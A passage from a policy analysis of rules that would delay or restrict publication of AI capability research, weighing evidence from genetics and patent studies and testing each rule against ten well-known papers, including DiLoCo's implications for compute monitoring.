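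The public project to sequence the human genome released its data within a day of producing them, while its competitor, Celera, sold access. From 2001 Celera controlled the genes that only it had sequenced, although everyone knew the public project would sequence them by 2003. Academics could use Celera's data for non-commercial research but couldn't redistribute them. Drug companies reportedly paid $5 million to $15 million a year for access, and needed another licence to sell anything they discovered.

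*Intellectual property rights and innovation* (Williams, 2012) compared 1,682 Celera genes with 2,851 that the public project sequenced in the same year. By 2009, the Celera genes averaged 1.2 papers each on their links to diseases and other traits, compared with 2.1 for the others. Laboratories offered diagnostic tests using 3.0% of the Celera genes and 5.4% of the others.

Part of that gap was there from the start, because the public project had given priority to genes of known medical interest. Williams estimates that Celera's terms caused a loss of about 20% to 30%. After she allowed for how much researchers had already written about each gene, the loss ranged, depending on the outcome, from about 15% of the average for papers to 23% for diagnostic tests and 35% for having at least a tentative link to a trait.

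Williams's cleanest comparison used only Celera's genes. The public project released 1,047 of them in 2002 and 635 in 2003, and nothing in the earlier literature predicted which would come first. Once both groups were public, they attracted similar numbers of new papers each year. Through 2009, however, the genes released later remained less likely to have a known link to a trait. Williams couldn't reject the possibility that an extra year of restriction permanently put research a full year behind, though the discoveries may still have come later.

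The 20% to 30% figure may overstate the loss to science as a whole, since some researchers probably studied other genes instead. Competition from Celera also seems to have sped up the public project, so some research may have happened earlier because of the company.

A later study, *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation* (Sampat and Williams, 2019), compared genes in successful and unsuccessful patent applications and found that gene patents, by contrast, had no important average effect on later research or investment. Both findings can be right, because a patent restricts the use of an invention but makes its details public, while Celera's contracts stopped scientists from passing the data on. If that difference explains the results, limits on sharing do more damage than limits on commercial use, and all rules on AI publication limit sharing.

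### Easier access to engineered mice

In the 1990s DuPont controlled patents on two ways of altering mouse genes, known as Cre-lox and Onco. A laboratory that wanted such a mouse was supposed to sign a licence, report its progress every year, avoid informal sharing and give the company a share of revenue from any resulting product. In 1998 and 1999 the NIH negotiated agreements that gave academics access on simple, royalty-free terms.

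Murray, Aghion and colleagues (2009), in *Of Mice and Academics*, tracked citations to the papers that first described each mouse. They compared 130 papers on Cre-lox and Onco mice with 2,041 on mice that the agreements didn't affect, most of which were made with a third method that was already freely available. Allowing two years for new work to reach print, they found that the agreements raised yearly citations by 30%. The gain was 22% in the first three years and 43% after that.

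Most of the growth came from newcomers. Citations by senior authors who had never cited the mouse before rose 38%, while the 13% rise among previous users could have been due to chance. The number of new keywords in the citing papers rose 26%, but the number of old keywords didn't rise. The American Economic Association's *Do intellectual property protections close off new research avenues* (2016) gives a plausible reason: a laboratory that already has access will continue its work, but one with an unusual idea won't pay a high entry cost for an experiment that may fail.

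If citations rose 30% when access became easier, the old terms had been suppressing about 23% of the citations that easier access would have produced (1 − 1/1.3). That is close to Williams's estimate, but the comparison with freely available mice may exaggerate the net gain, because a laboratory that switched from one of those mice to a Cre-lox mouse would have added to Cre-lox citations while reducing citations in the comparison group. The Cre-lox result also rests on only 28 original papers.

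In the version of their study published in 2016, Murray and colleagues report that greater openness did not reduce the creation of new engineered mice. This is evidence against an argument that supporters of restrictions might make, that open access removes the reward for making new tools.

### Earlier publication of patents

The closest match to an embargo is a 1999 US law that required the Patent Office to publish most applications 18 months after filing, rather than when it granted the patent. Hegde, Herkenhoff and Zhu (2023), in *Patent Publication and Innovation*, estimate that this brought disclosure forward by about a year and a half. They compared the US patents with "twin" European patents that the law didn't cover. After the change, the US patents received more citations, and sooner.

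After patent applications were disclosed earlier, highly similar patents overlapped less and applicants abandoned fewer applications, which suggests that the change saved firms from duplicating each other's work. Hegde and colleagues also found that firms increased their research spending by 4% for each standard deviation of exposure to long patent delays. In biomedicine, *Patent Publication and the Market for Ideas* reports that companies licensed inventions about ten months sooner.

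An embargo on AI methods would presumably lead to duplicated work, because several laboratories might spend months developing a method that another team had already deposited with the office. This waste is partly intended if the rule is meant to slow capability research, but it has no benefit when the office holds a statistician's paper by mistake.

### Would AI research lose more or less?

None of these studies concerns AI, where the loss could be larger or smaller. AI methods have many substitutes. If an office holds back one optimizer, researchers can use another, whereas a scientist studying a disease may need one particular gene. Rivals may also rediscover an AI method within months, which ends the restriction early. AI researchers share preprints (papers posted online before formal review), so they can build on a method as soon as the office releases it.

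Delay matters more in fields where results go out of date quickly. A gene remains worth studying for decades, but a training method may be obsolete in three years. A six-month embargo would take up a sixth of those three years, but only 2.5% of the useful life of a result that lasts twenty. Some evidence from patents suggests that computing is sensitive to restrictions. According to a summary by SSTI, a nonprofit that follows innovation policy, Williams concluded in later work that cancelling patents increased follow-on invention in computing and electronics but had little effect in drugs and chemicals.

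How much a field loses also depends on how many of its papers the rule covers. Suppose a rule covers a share *h* of a field's results and reduces later work on each by a share *m*, and that a share *r* of the displaced effort goes into other work of equal value. Then

net loss = *h* × *m* × (1 − *r*).

Suppose restricting a result displaces 25% of the follow-on work on it, near the middle of Williams's range, and half the displaced effort finds an equally good use. A rule that covers 40% of papers on optimization would then reduce that field's follow-on work by 5%, while one that covers 1% would reduce it by about 0.1%. A publication ban would displace more work than Celera's restrictions did, because people could still use Celera's data or wait two years for its free release. If a ban displaced 80%, the field would lose 16% of its follow-on work under the broad rule. These inputs are guesses,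 apart from the 25%, but they show why a drafter should worry about scope first. Cutting coverage from 40% to 1% reduces the loss fortyfold, which no plausible change in the length of an embargo could match.

### AI companies are already disclosing less

OpenAI described GPT-3 in detail in 2020, but its 2023 technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's size, architecture, training data and training method. DeepMind's six-month embargo came later. The average score on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a Stanford-based academic project that rates companies' disclosure out of 100, fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. Its researchers made the criteria harder in between, which accounts for part of the fall.

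Nobody seems to have measured how much other researchers have lost because AI companies withhold results. Counting company papers wouldn't measure the loss, because a company can publish as many papers as before and leave out the useful parts. A fair comparison is also hard to find, because companies withhold their most valuable methods, just as wartime officials chose important patents to keep secret. Developers such as DeepSeek and the Allen Institute have also published training recipes that fill some of the gap. The loss could be large for research on how frontier models behave during training and close to zero for research on small models, but this is a guess.

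### Vague boundaries stop permitted work

A restriction can also deter research that it allows. Celera let academics use its data freely for non-commercial work, but one scientist told Williams she was unsure whether she could share the data with her own graduate students. Others may have worried that their projects would later become commercial. Williams suggests this uncertainty was one reason research was lost, but she could not measure how much it contributed.

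A researcher deciding whether to start a project has to guess how likely the rule is to block the result. Let *V* be the value of a publishable result to the researcher, *c* the cost of the work and *q* the guessed chance of a block. If a blocked paper is worth nothing, the project is worth starting only when

(1 − *q*)*V* > *c*.

Suppose *V* is 1.25 times *c*. The researcher will then drop the project if *q*, their estimate of the chance that the paper will be blocked, is above 20%. An office might block only 2% of such papers, but a researcher who guesses 25% because the rule is unclear will never start the work. Doctoral students are likely to be more cautious, since one blocked project can leave them without a thesis.

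The MIRI drafts would create this problem because they leave the line between Controlled and Banned research undefined. Officials' caution matters too. In wartime, one official wrote that the "natural tendency" was to play it safe and leave an order in place. Gross found that one agency's records marked only 311 of 4,837 orders as cancelled. Lifting an order early required four agencies to agree and took two to six months. An applicant who knew this would have had good reason to choose another subject.

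A numerical threshold is easier to apply than a phrase like "materially advance". The office could also publish a list of exempt work, with examples from each neighbouring field, and give advance opinions that bind it even if it later changes its mind. Short anonymous summaries of past decisions would help researchers predict future ones. These measures would make evasion somewhat easier, since researchers could design a paper to fall just below a published threshold. For adjacent science, the added clarity is worth that risk because most of these researchers have no reason to evade the rules.

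### What a regulator could track

The office should start collecting figures at least a year before the rule takes effect, or it will have nothing to compare them with.

| Indicator | Warning sign | Other possible cause |
|---|---|---|
| Submissions by field | A fall in a field that the rule was meant to leave alone | Fashion or funding has moved elsewhere |
| Time to clearance | The slowest tenth of papers miss conference deadlines | A seasonal rush |
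| Share of papers cleared | Nearly all papers from one field pass review | Authors have learned to remove sensitive details |
| Changes of topic | Established researchers leave a covered field | Retirement, or jobs in industry |
| Citations from adjacent fields | Fewer first-time citations by outsiders | A newer method has replaced the old one |

A clearance rate of 99% means that the office is delaying a hundred papers to catch one. If the rate rises while submissions fall, authors may be giving up on doubtful papers before anyone reviews them. The office should publish the slowest clearance times as well as the median, because the median could be eight days even if a few students waited four months.

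The office could track changes of topic by listing everyone who published in a field during the two years before the rule and counting how many still do so afterwards. It should report small institutions separately, since small firms reacted most to wartime secrecy. The mouse study suggests tracking citations from newcomers, because total citations can hold steady for years while existing users keep citing the work and no new ones start.

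Any count of lost papers needs a comparison group. Suppose submissions in optimization, which the rule partly covers, fall from 1,000 to 900 a year, while those in numerical analysis, which it doesn't cover, rise from 1,000 to 1,050. If optimization would otherwise have grown at the same rate, it has lost 150 papers, or about 14%. But some authors may have moved from one field to the other. Together, the two fields fell from 2,000 papers to 1,950 when they might have reached 2,100, a combined loss of about 7%. The office should publish both figures.

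Submissions and clearance times will show trouble within months, but citations take years. The office could learn more from citations if it drew lots whenever it couldn't decide between a three-month and a six-month hold. This would give it two comparable groups, like the Celera genes released in 2002 and 2003. It would need many papers, because a few receive most of the citations. If the standard deviation of citations is twice the average, detecting a 25% fall takes about 1,000 papers in each group, and an office with 200 such papers a year would need ten years to collect them. It could use a simpler measure, for example the share of papers cited by anyone in an adjacent field within two years of release. Detecting a fall from 40% to 30% would take about 360 papers in each group, which the office could enrol in under four years.

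## Applying each rule to the same ten papers

The wording of a rule matters most for papers its drafters never had in mind. To see how the rules would work in practice, take ten real results and decide what each rule would have done with them on the day they appeared. Six of the results are capability-relevant:

- *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani and colleagues, 2017) introduced the Transformer.
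- *FlashAttention* (Dao and colleagues, 2022) made the attention step of a Transformer faster by reducing memory traffic.
- *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann and colleagues, 2022) is DeepMind's Chinchilla paper on how to divide computation between a model's size and its training text.
- Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, trained language models on groups of chips with slow connections between them.
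- *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) described how reinforcement learning taught a model to reason.
- *Muon* (Jordan and colleagues, 2024) is the blog post about the optimizer.

The other four belong to adjacent science:

- Ghadimi and Lan (2013) proved how quickly stochastic gradient descent, the basic method for training neural networks, settles down on a large class of difficult problems.
- Mante, Sussillo and colleagues (2013) trained a recurrent network on a task that monkeys had learned, and compared its activity with recordings from the monkeys' brains.
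- *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao and colleagues, 2024), from OpenAI, broke GPT-4's internal activity down into features that people can often interpret.
- In October 2026 OpenAI released a new algorithm for the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into frequencies. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists it as "Exact Fourier transforms below n log n".

Suppose that each rule already existed when these results appeared, bound all the authors wherever they lived, and covered blog posts and code as well as papers. The rules are:

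- The broad ban is *Article VIII* of the book treaty, with everything it restricts treated as Banned. It covers any improvement, however small, to the methods used to create frontier models, and all "distributed or decentralized training methods".
- The recipe rule applies to work whose experiments used more than 10²² FLOP. Authors must withhold the data mixture, full-scale settings, order of stages, fixes for failures and formulas for choosing a model's size. They may publish the method itself.
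- The embargo lasts six months. It applies to a method that trains a general-purpose model to the same performance at least 1.2 times more cheaply, in FLOP or chip-hours. Even a small language model counts as general-purpose if it learns from ordinary text.
- Under the review rule, organisations able to train a frontier model submit all their papers to a board. The board clears any paper that wouldn't meet the embargo's test. It delays the others for six months if rivals would probably find the method within a year, and refuses them if not.
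- Tiered access covers the same methods as the embargo. Authors publish the result and the size of the gain at once, but only approved readers see the method.

In the table, "restricted" means that authors cannot publish the main finding, and "split" means that they publish part of the work and withhold the rest. A miss is a capability-relevant result that a rule leaves free. A wrongful catch is an adjacent paper that a rule does not leave free.

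| Result | Broad ban | Recipe rule | Embargo | Review | Tiered access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Restricted | Free | Free* | Free* | Free* |
| FlashAttention | Restricted | Free | Delayed | Free | Split |
| Chinchilla | Restricted | Restricted | Delayed | Restricted | Split |
| DiLoCo | Restricted | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Restricted | Split | Delayed | Delayed | Split |
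| Muon | Restricted | Free | Delayed | Free | Split |
| Gradient descent theorem | Restricted | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Model of brain activity | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Sparse autoencoders | Free | Split | Free | Free | Free |
| Fourier transform | Free | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Misses | 0 | 4 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| Wrongful catches | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

\* Hindsight would change this verdict.

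Ten papers chosen because they are famous or awkward can illustrate the rules, but they can't provide an estimate of error rates. Even if the four adjacent papers were a random sample, a rule that wrongly caught half of all such papers would catch none of the four one time in sixteen.

The broad ban blocks all six capability papers and wrongly blocks only one other, but that count understates the harm. The wrongly blocked paper, by Ghadimi and Lan, includes a version of gradient descent that gives more reliable results. The ban counts this as an improvement, so an official would have to block the paper and a good deal of other optimization theory. The count also leaves out what other sciences would have lost if the six capability papers had been blocked. The protein model AlphaFold 2, for example, relies on attention, the Transformer's central mechanism.

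The review rule misses FlashAttention and Muon because both were developed outside the organisations that had to submit papers. The recipe rule catches DeepSeek-R1 only because the rule's threshold is low. Scher and colleagues estimate that R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, so a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have missed it.

### The Transformer as a translation model

In June 2017 an official couldn't have known that the Transformer would become the basis of general-purpose AI. "Attention Is All You Need" presented it as a translation model, so the three rules that cover gains in general-purpose models would have allowed the paper to be published.

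However, "Attention Is All You Need" made the size of the improvement plain. It estimated that the smaller of its two main models took 3.3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP to train. That model translated English into German better than a combination of older models that had taken about 23 times as much computation to train. Gundlach and colleagues now estimate that, for predicting text, the Transformer was about 77 times as efficient as the LSTM at 2017 levels of computation. The paper also hinted that the design would work on other tasks, since it reported a test on English grammar and plans to try images, audio and video.

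Without the words "general-purpose", the embargo would have delayed the Transformer, but also many papers on image and speech recognition, most of which did little to advance general AI.

Adding language to the list of covered subjects would do less damage, but that choice is obvious only in hindsight. In 2016 the most striking AI system was AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, and a drafter might well have restricted game-playing instead. In a note to *Article VIII*, MIRI points out that AlphaGo's development doesn't fit neatly into the stages of training that companies use now. Any list of subjects is likely to go out of date in the same way.

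### DiLoCo and the limits of monitoring

DiLoCo may matter more to a halt than any optimizer, even though it doesn't reduce the computation needed for training, because it lets groups of chips train a model together over slower connections. In ordinary training, the chips exchange their results after every step, which requires very fast connections. With DiLoCo, each group trains its own copy of the model for hundreds of steps. The groups then average their changes, apply that average to a shared model and start again from there. Douillard and colleagues found that eight groups did as well as fully synchronised training while communicating 500 times less.

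Training methods that need less communication between chips weaken monitoring. The agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues lets inspectors slow the connections between chips so that a data centre can run existing models but not train new ones. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers limits so tight that communication takes over 99% of the training time. Suppose each step needs one hour of calculation and 99 hours of communication. If the chips communicate 500 times less, the 99 hours become about 12 minutes, and each step takes only about a fifth longer than the calculation alone.

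DiLoCo also makes small clusters more useful together. The same agreement leaves a cluster of sixteen H100s unmonitored, partly because the cluster would need two years to perform 10²⁴ FLOP, even using fast low-precision (FP8) arithmetic at half its rated speed. Eight such clusters in different cities could do it in three months if DiLoCo worked as well at that scale. The training run would need approval, but inspectors would not be monitoring any of the sites.

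None of the rules based on gains or FLOP catches DiLoCo, because its gain in computation is about 1 and its largest model had only 400 million parameters. The review board would also have cleared the paper, since the board's questions deal with capability. The broad ban catches DiLoCo because distributed training is one of the ban's listed subjects, and an official could have seen from the title alone that the paper was about it.

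The November 2025 agreement is less clear. It restricts distributed methods that "would enable ASI development outside of monitored facilities", and nobody could have judged in 2023, from experiments on small models, whether DiLoCo would do that. Later evidence has made DiLoCo look more important. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), follow-up work found that such methods become more effective as models grow, and in some settings outperform ordinary training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) reports that startups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents, though it is unclear whether they can keep up with the frontier.

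The book treaty's clause is too broad, though. Every frontier model trains on thousands of chips, so "distributed" could cover ordinary methods of dividing work among chips in one building. DiLoCo is also a variant of federated averaging, which hospitals can use to train a shared model without pooling their patients' records. A better clause would cover only methods that cut communication at least tenfold when training general-purpose models.

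An embargo is more useful for DiLoCo than for an optimizer, because inspectors have specific work to do during the delay, such as finding another way to tell training from ordinary use or starting to look for small clusters that exchange data regularly. Some critics doubt this would be enough. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an argument by Mueller that governing AI computation would require total control of distributed computing, which he considers unrealistic at best.

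### FlashAttention, the Fourier transform and what to count

FlashAttention produces exactly the same output as ordinary attention. It recalculates some intermediate values because that is quicker than fetching them from memory. This takes slightly more arithmetic, but FlashAttention trained GPT-2 up to three times faster than a widely used program. Its gain in FLOP is therefore slightly below 1, and the embargo covers it only because the rule also counts chip-hours. A drafter unfamiliar with such methods might easily have left chip-hours out of the rule.

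The Fourier algorithm has the opposite problem. The standard method, the fast Fourier transform, takes about *n* log *n* operations for *n* samples. OpenAI's new algorithm takes about *n*(log *n*)^(1 − *ε*), where *ε* is 10⁻¹³ (Cook, *Faster Fourier Transform*, 2026). For a million samples, log *n* is about 20, so the saving is about three parts in ten trillion, before allowing for constant factors.

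Cook calls the result amazing but of no practical value for now. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) doesn't expect anyone to use the algorithm soon either, but he is sure some ideas in OpenAI's collection would have practical value once mathematicians understood them.

Cook also wondered whether the tiny saving would grow, and within seven weeks it did. On 24 November OpenAI proved that the number of operations needed is about *n* times the square root of log *n*. *The FFT Is Not Optimal, OpenAI Claims* (Maier, 2026) calculates that this could reduce the operations for a million samples by at most a factor of four or five, again ignoring constant factors. But the proof counts only arithmetic operations, while real programs spend most of their time moving data. An official who counted only operations would wrongly worry about the Fourier result and wrongly clear FlashAttention.

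The broad ban allows publication of the Fourier algorithm because the algorithm wouldn't make AI development more efficient in practice. A cautious official might still hesitate over another result in the same collection, a proof that two *n*-by-*n* matrices can be multiplied in roughly *n*^(9/4) steps. Most of the arithmetic in training is matrix multiplication, so the result could seem dangerous even if the algorithm never runs faster on a real chip. Requiring a measured efficiency gain in an actual training run would settle both cases without an argument about theory.

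### A safety paper above the FLOP threshold

A sparse autoencoder is a second network that describes a language model's internal activity as a combination of a few features. Gao and colleagues trained one with 16 million features on 40 billion tokens (pieces of text), using GPT-4's activity. OpenAI hasn't published the width of GPT-4's layers, but if it were 10,000 numbers, matching the activity to the features would take about

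2 × 16 million × 10,000 × 40 billion ≈ 1.3 × 10²² FLOP.

The paper would therefore probably exceed the recipe rule's threshold. OpenAI would have to withhold its full-scale settings and its formulas for choosing the autoencoder's size, which other safety researchers would need to study a large model the same way. The rule could avoid this by counting only the computation used to train general-purpose models. Without that limit, it would cover more interpretability research as researchers studied larger models.

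### Building a combined rule

A combined rule could start with a short list of subjects, since DiLoCo shows that a gain threshold is not enough. Three entries would do:

- methods that make general-purpose models more capable or cheaper to train;
- methods for training such models over slow connections or hiding the training from inspectors;
- complete training recipes for models that score near the frontier on capability tests.

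Everything else would be free, and its authors wouldn't have to submit anything.

Authors anywhere whose work fell under the subject list would fill in a short form, and one reader would check it within ten working days. If the office missed the deadline, the authors could publish. The reader would flag a training method if it had a measured gain of at least 1.2x in FLOP or chip-hours, and a distributed method if it cut communication at least tenfold. The reader would always flag near-frontier recipes. Screening by subject would cover academics and hobbyists, whom a list of companies leaves out.

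Flagged work would wait six months from the date of deposit, or less if the method appeared elsewhere. In the United States, a judge would probably have to approve any delay beyond the first two weeks. When the hold ended, the authors could publish the idea. The office could keep only named data, settings or code under tiered access, and only if it explained in writing why they were still sensitive.

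Those limits would expire after two years. The rule would lapse after three years unless the legislature renewed it, so someone would have to reconsider the list.

| Result | At the screen | After six months |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Free* | Free |
| FlashAttention | Delayed | Free |
| Chinchilla | Delayed | Free |
| DiLoCo | Delayed | Free |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Delayed | Split for up to two years |
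| Muon | Delayed | Free |
| The four adjacent papers | Free | Free |

\* Hindsight would change this verdict.

The combined rule misses one paper and wrongly catches none, but this is weak evidence in its favour because its drafters worded it to account for the other rules' mistakes on these same papers. A fair test would need papers the drafters hadn't seen.

The rule is also less strict than the table may suggest. Chinchilla's finding fits in a sentence, so the office would have nothing worth withholding after six months. With DeepSeek-R1, the office could withhold the training data and settings, but everyone would learn that rewarding correct answers works. If the rule were only national, the hold on R1 might have ended almost at once, because Moonshot AI described a similar approach for its Kimi k1.5 model the same week.

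### Running costs

Suppose, as in the earlier example, that authors write 50,000 machine learning papers a year. If 3,000 fell under the list and each took an hour to screen, screening would take 3,000 hours. If the reader flagged 500 of them, and two people each spent six hours per paper deciding what the authors could eventually release, that would add 6,000 hours. Together, this work would occupy about five full-time experts for the year. Screening all 50,000 papers at an hour each would take about 28 experts, before any further review. The office would need other staff for appeals, the register of held papers and the server.

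It should also test some of the claimed gains. Fifty test runs of 10²² FLOP, at about $11,000 each, would cost $550,000 a year. Authors would bear the largest burden, because holding 500 papers for six months each adds up to 250 years of waiting. These inputs are guesses, except for the price of a test run.

A list of subjects also works better for papers written by AI. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* explains that an internal model produced the results OpenAI released in October, and Aaronson counts 372 papers. A board that reviewed everything from listed companies would have received all of them at once. Even at an hour each, one reader would have needed more than nine weeks to review them. Under the combined rule, OpenAI could have published nearly all of them without asking.

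### Signs that the combined rule is failing

Besides tracking damage to neighbouring fields, the office should test its list every year. It could collect the methods that developers of the best open models report using, as Barnett did for Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and count how many the list would have flagged when each method first appeared. If the list would have missed more than half, the office is probably restricting the wrong subjects. Adding a subject for every miss would make the list as broad as the ban it replaced after a few years. Whenever the office adds a subject, it should therefore have to remove another or show that the existing ones are still useful.

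Authors may also learn to avoid the list by presenting general methods as narrow applications. To detect this, the office could look for papers on translation or weather forecasting whose methods appear in general-purpose models within a year.

For distributed training, the office should ask inspectors what they changed during each six-month hold. If they changed nothing, the hold only delayed the authors. For tiered access, if more than about a tenth of flagged papers stay partly closed after six months, officials are probably using the tiers to extend embargoes, and the legislature should let that power lapse.
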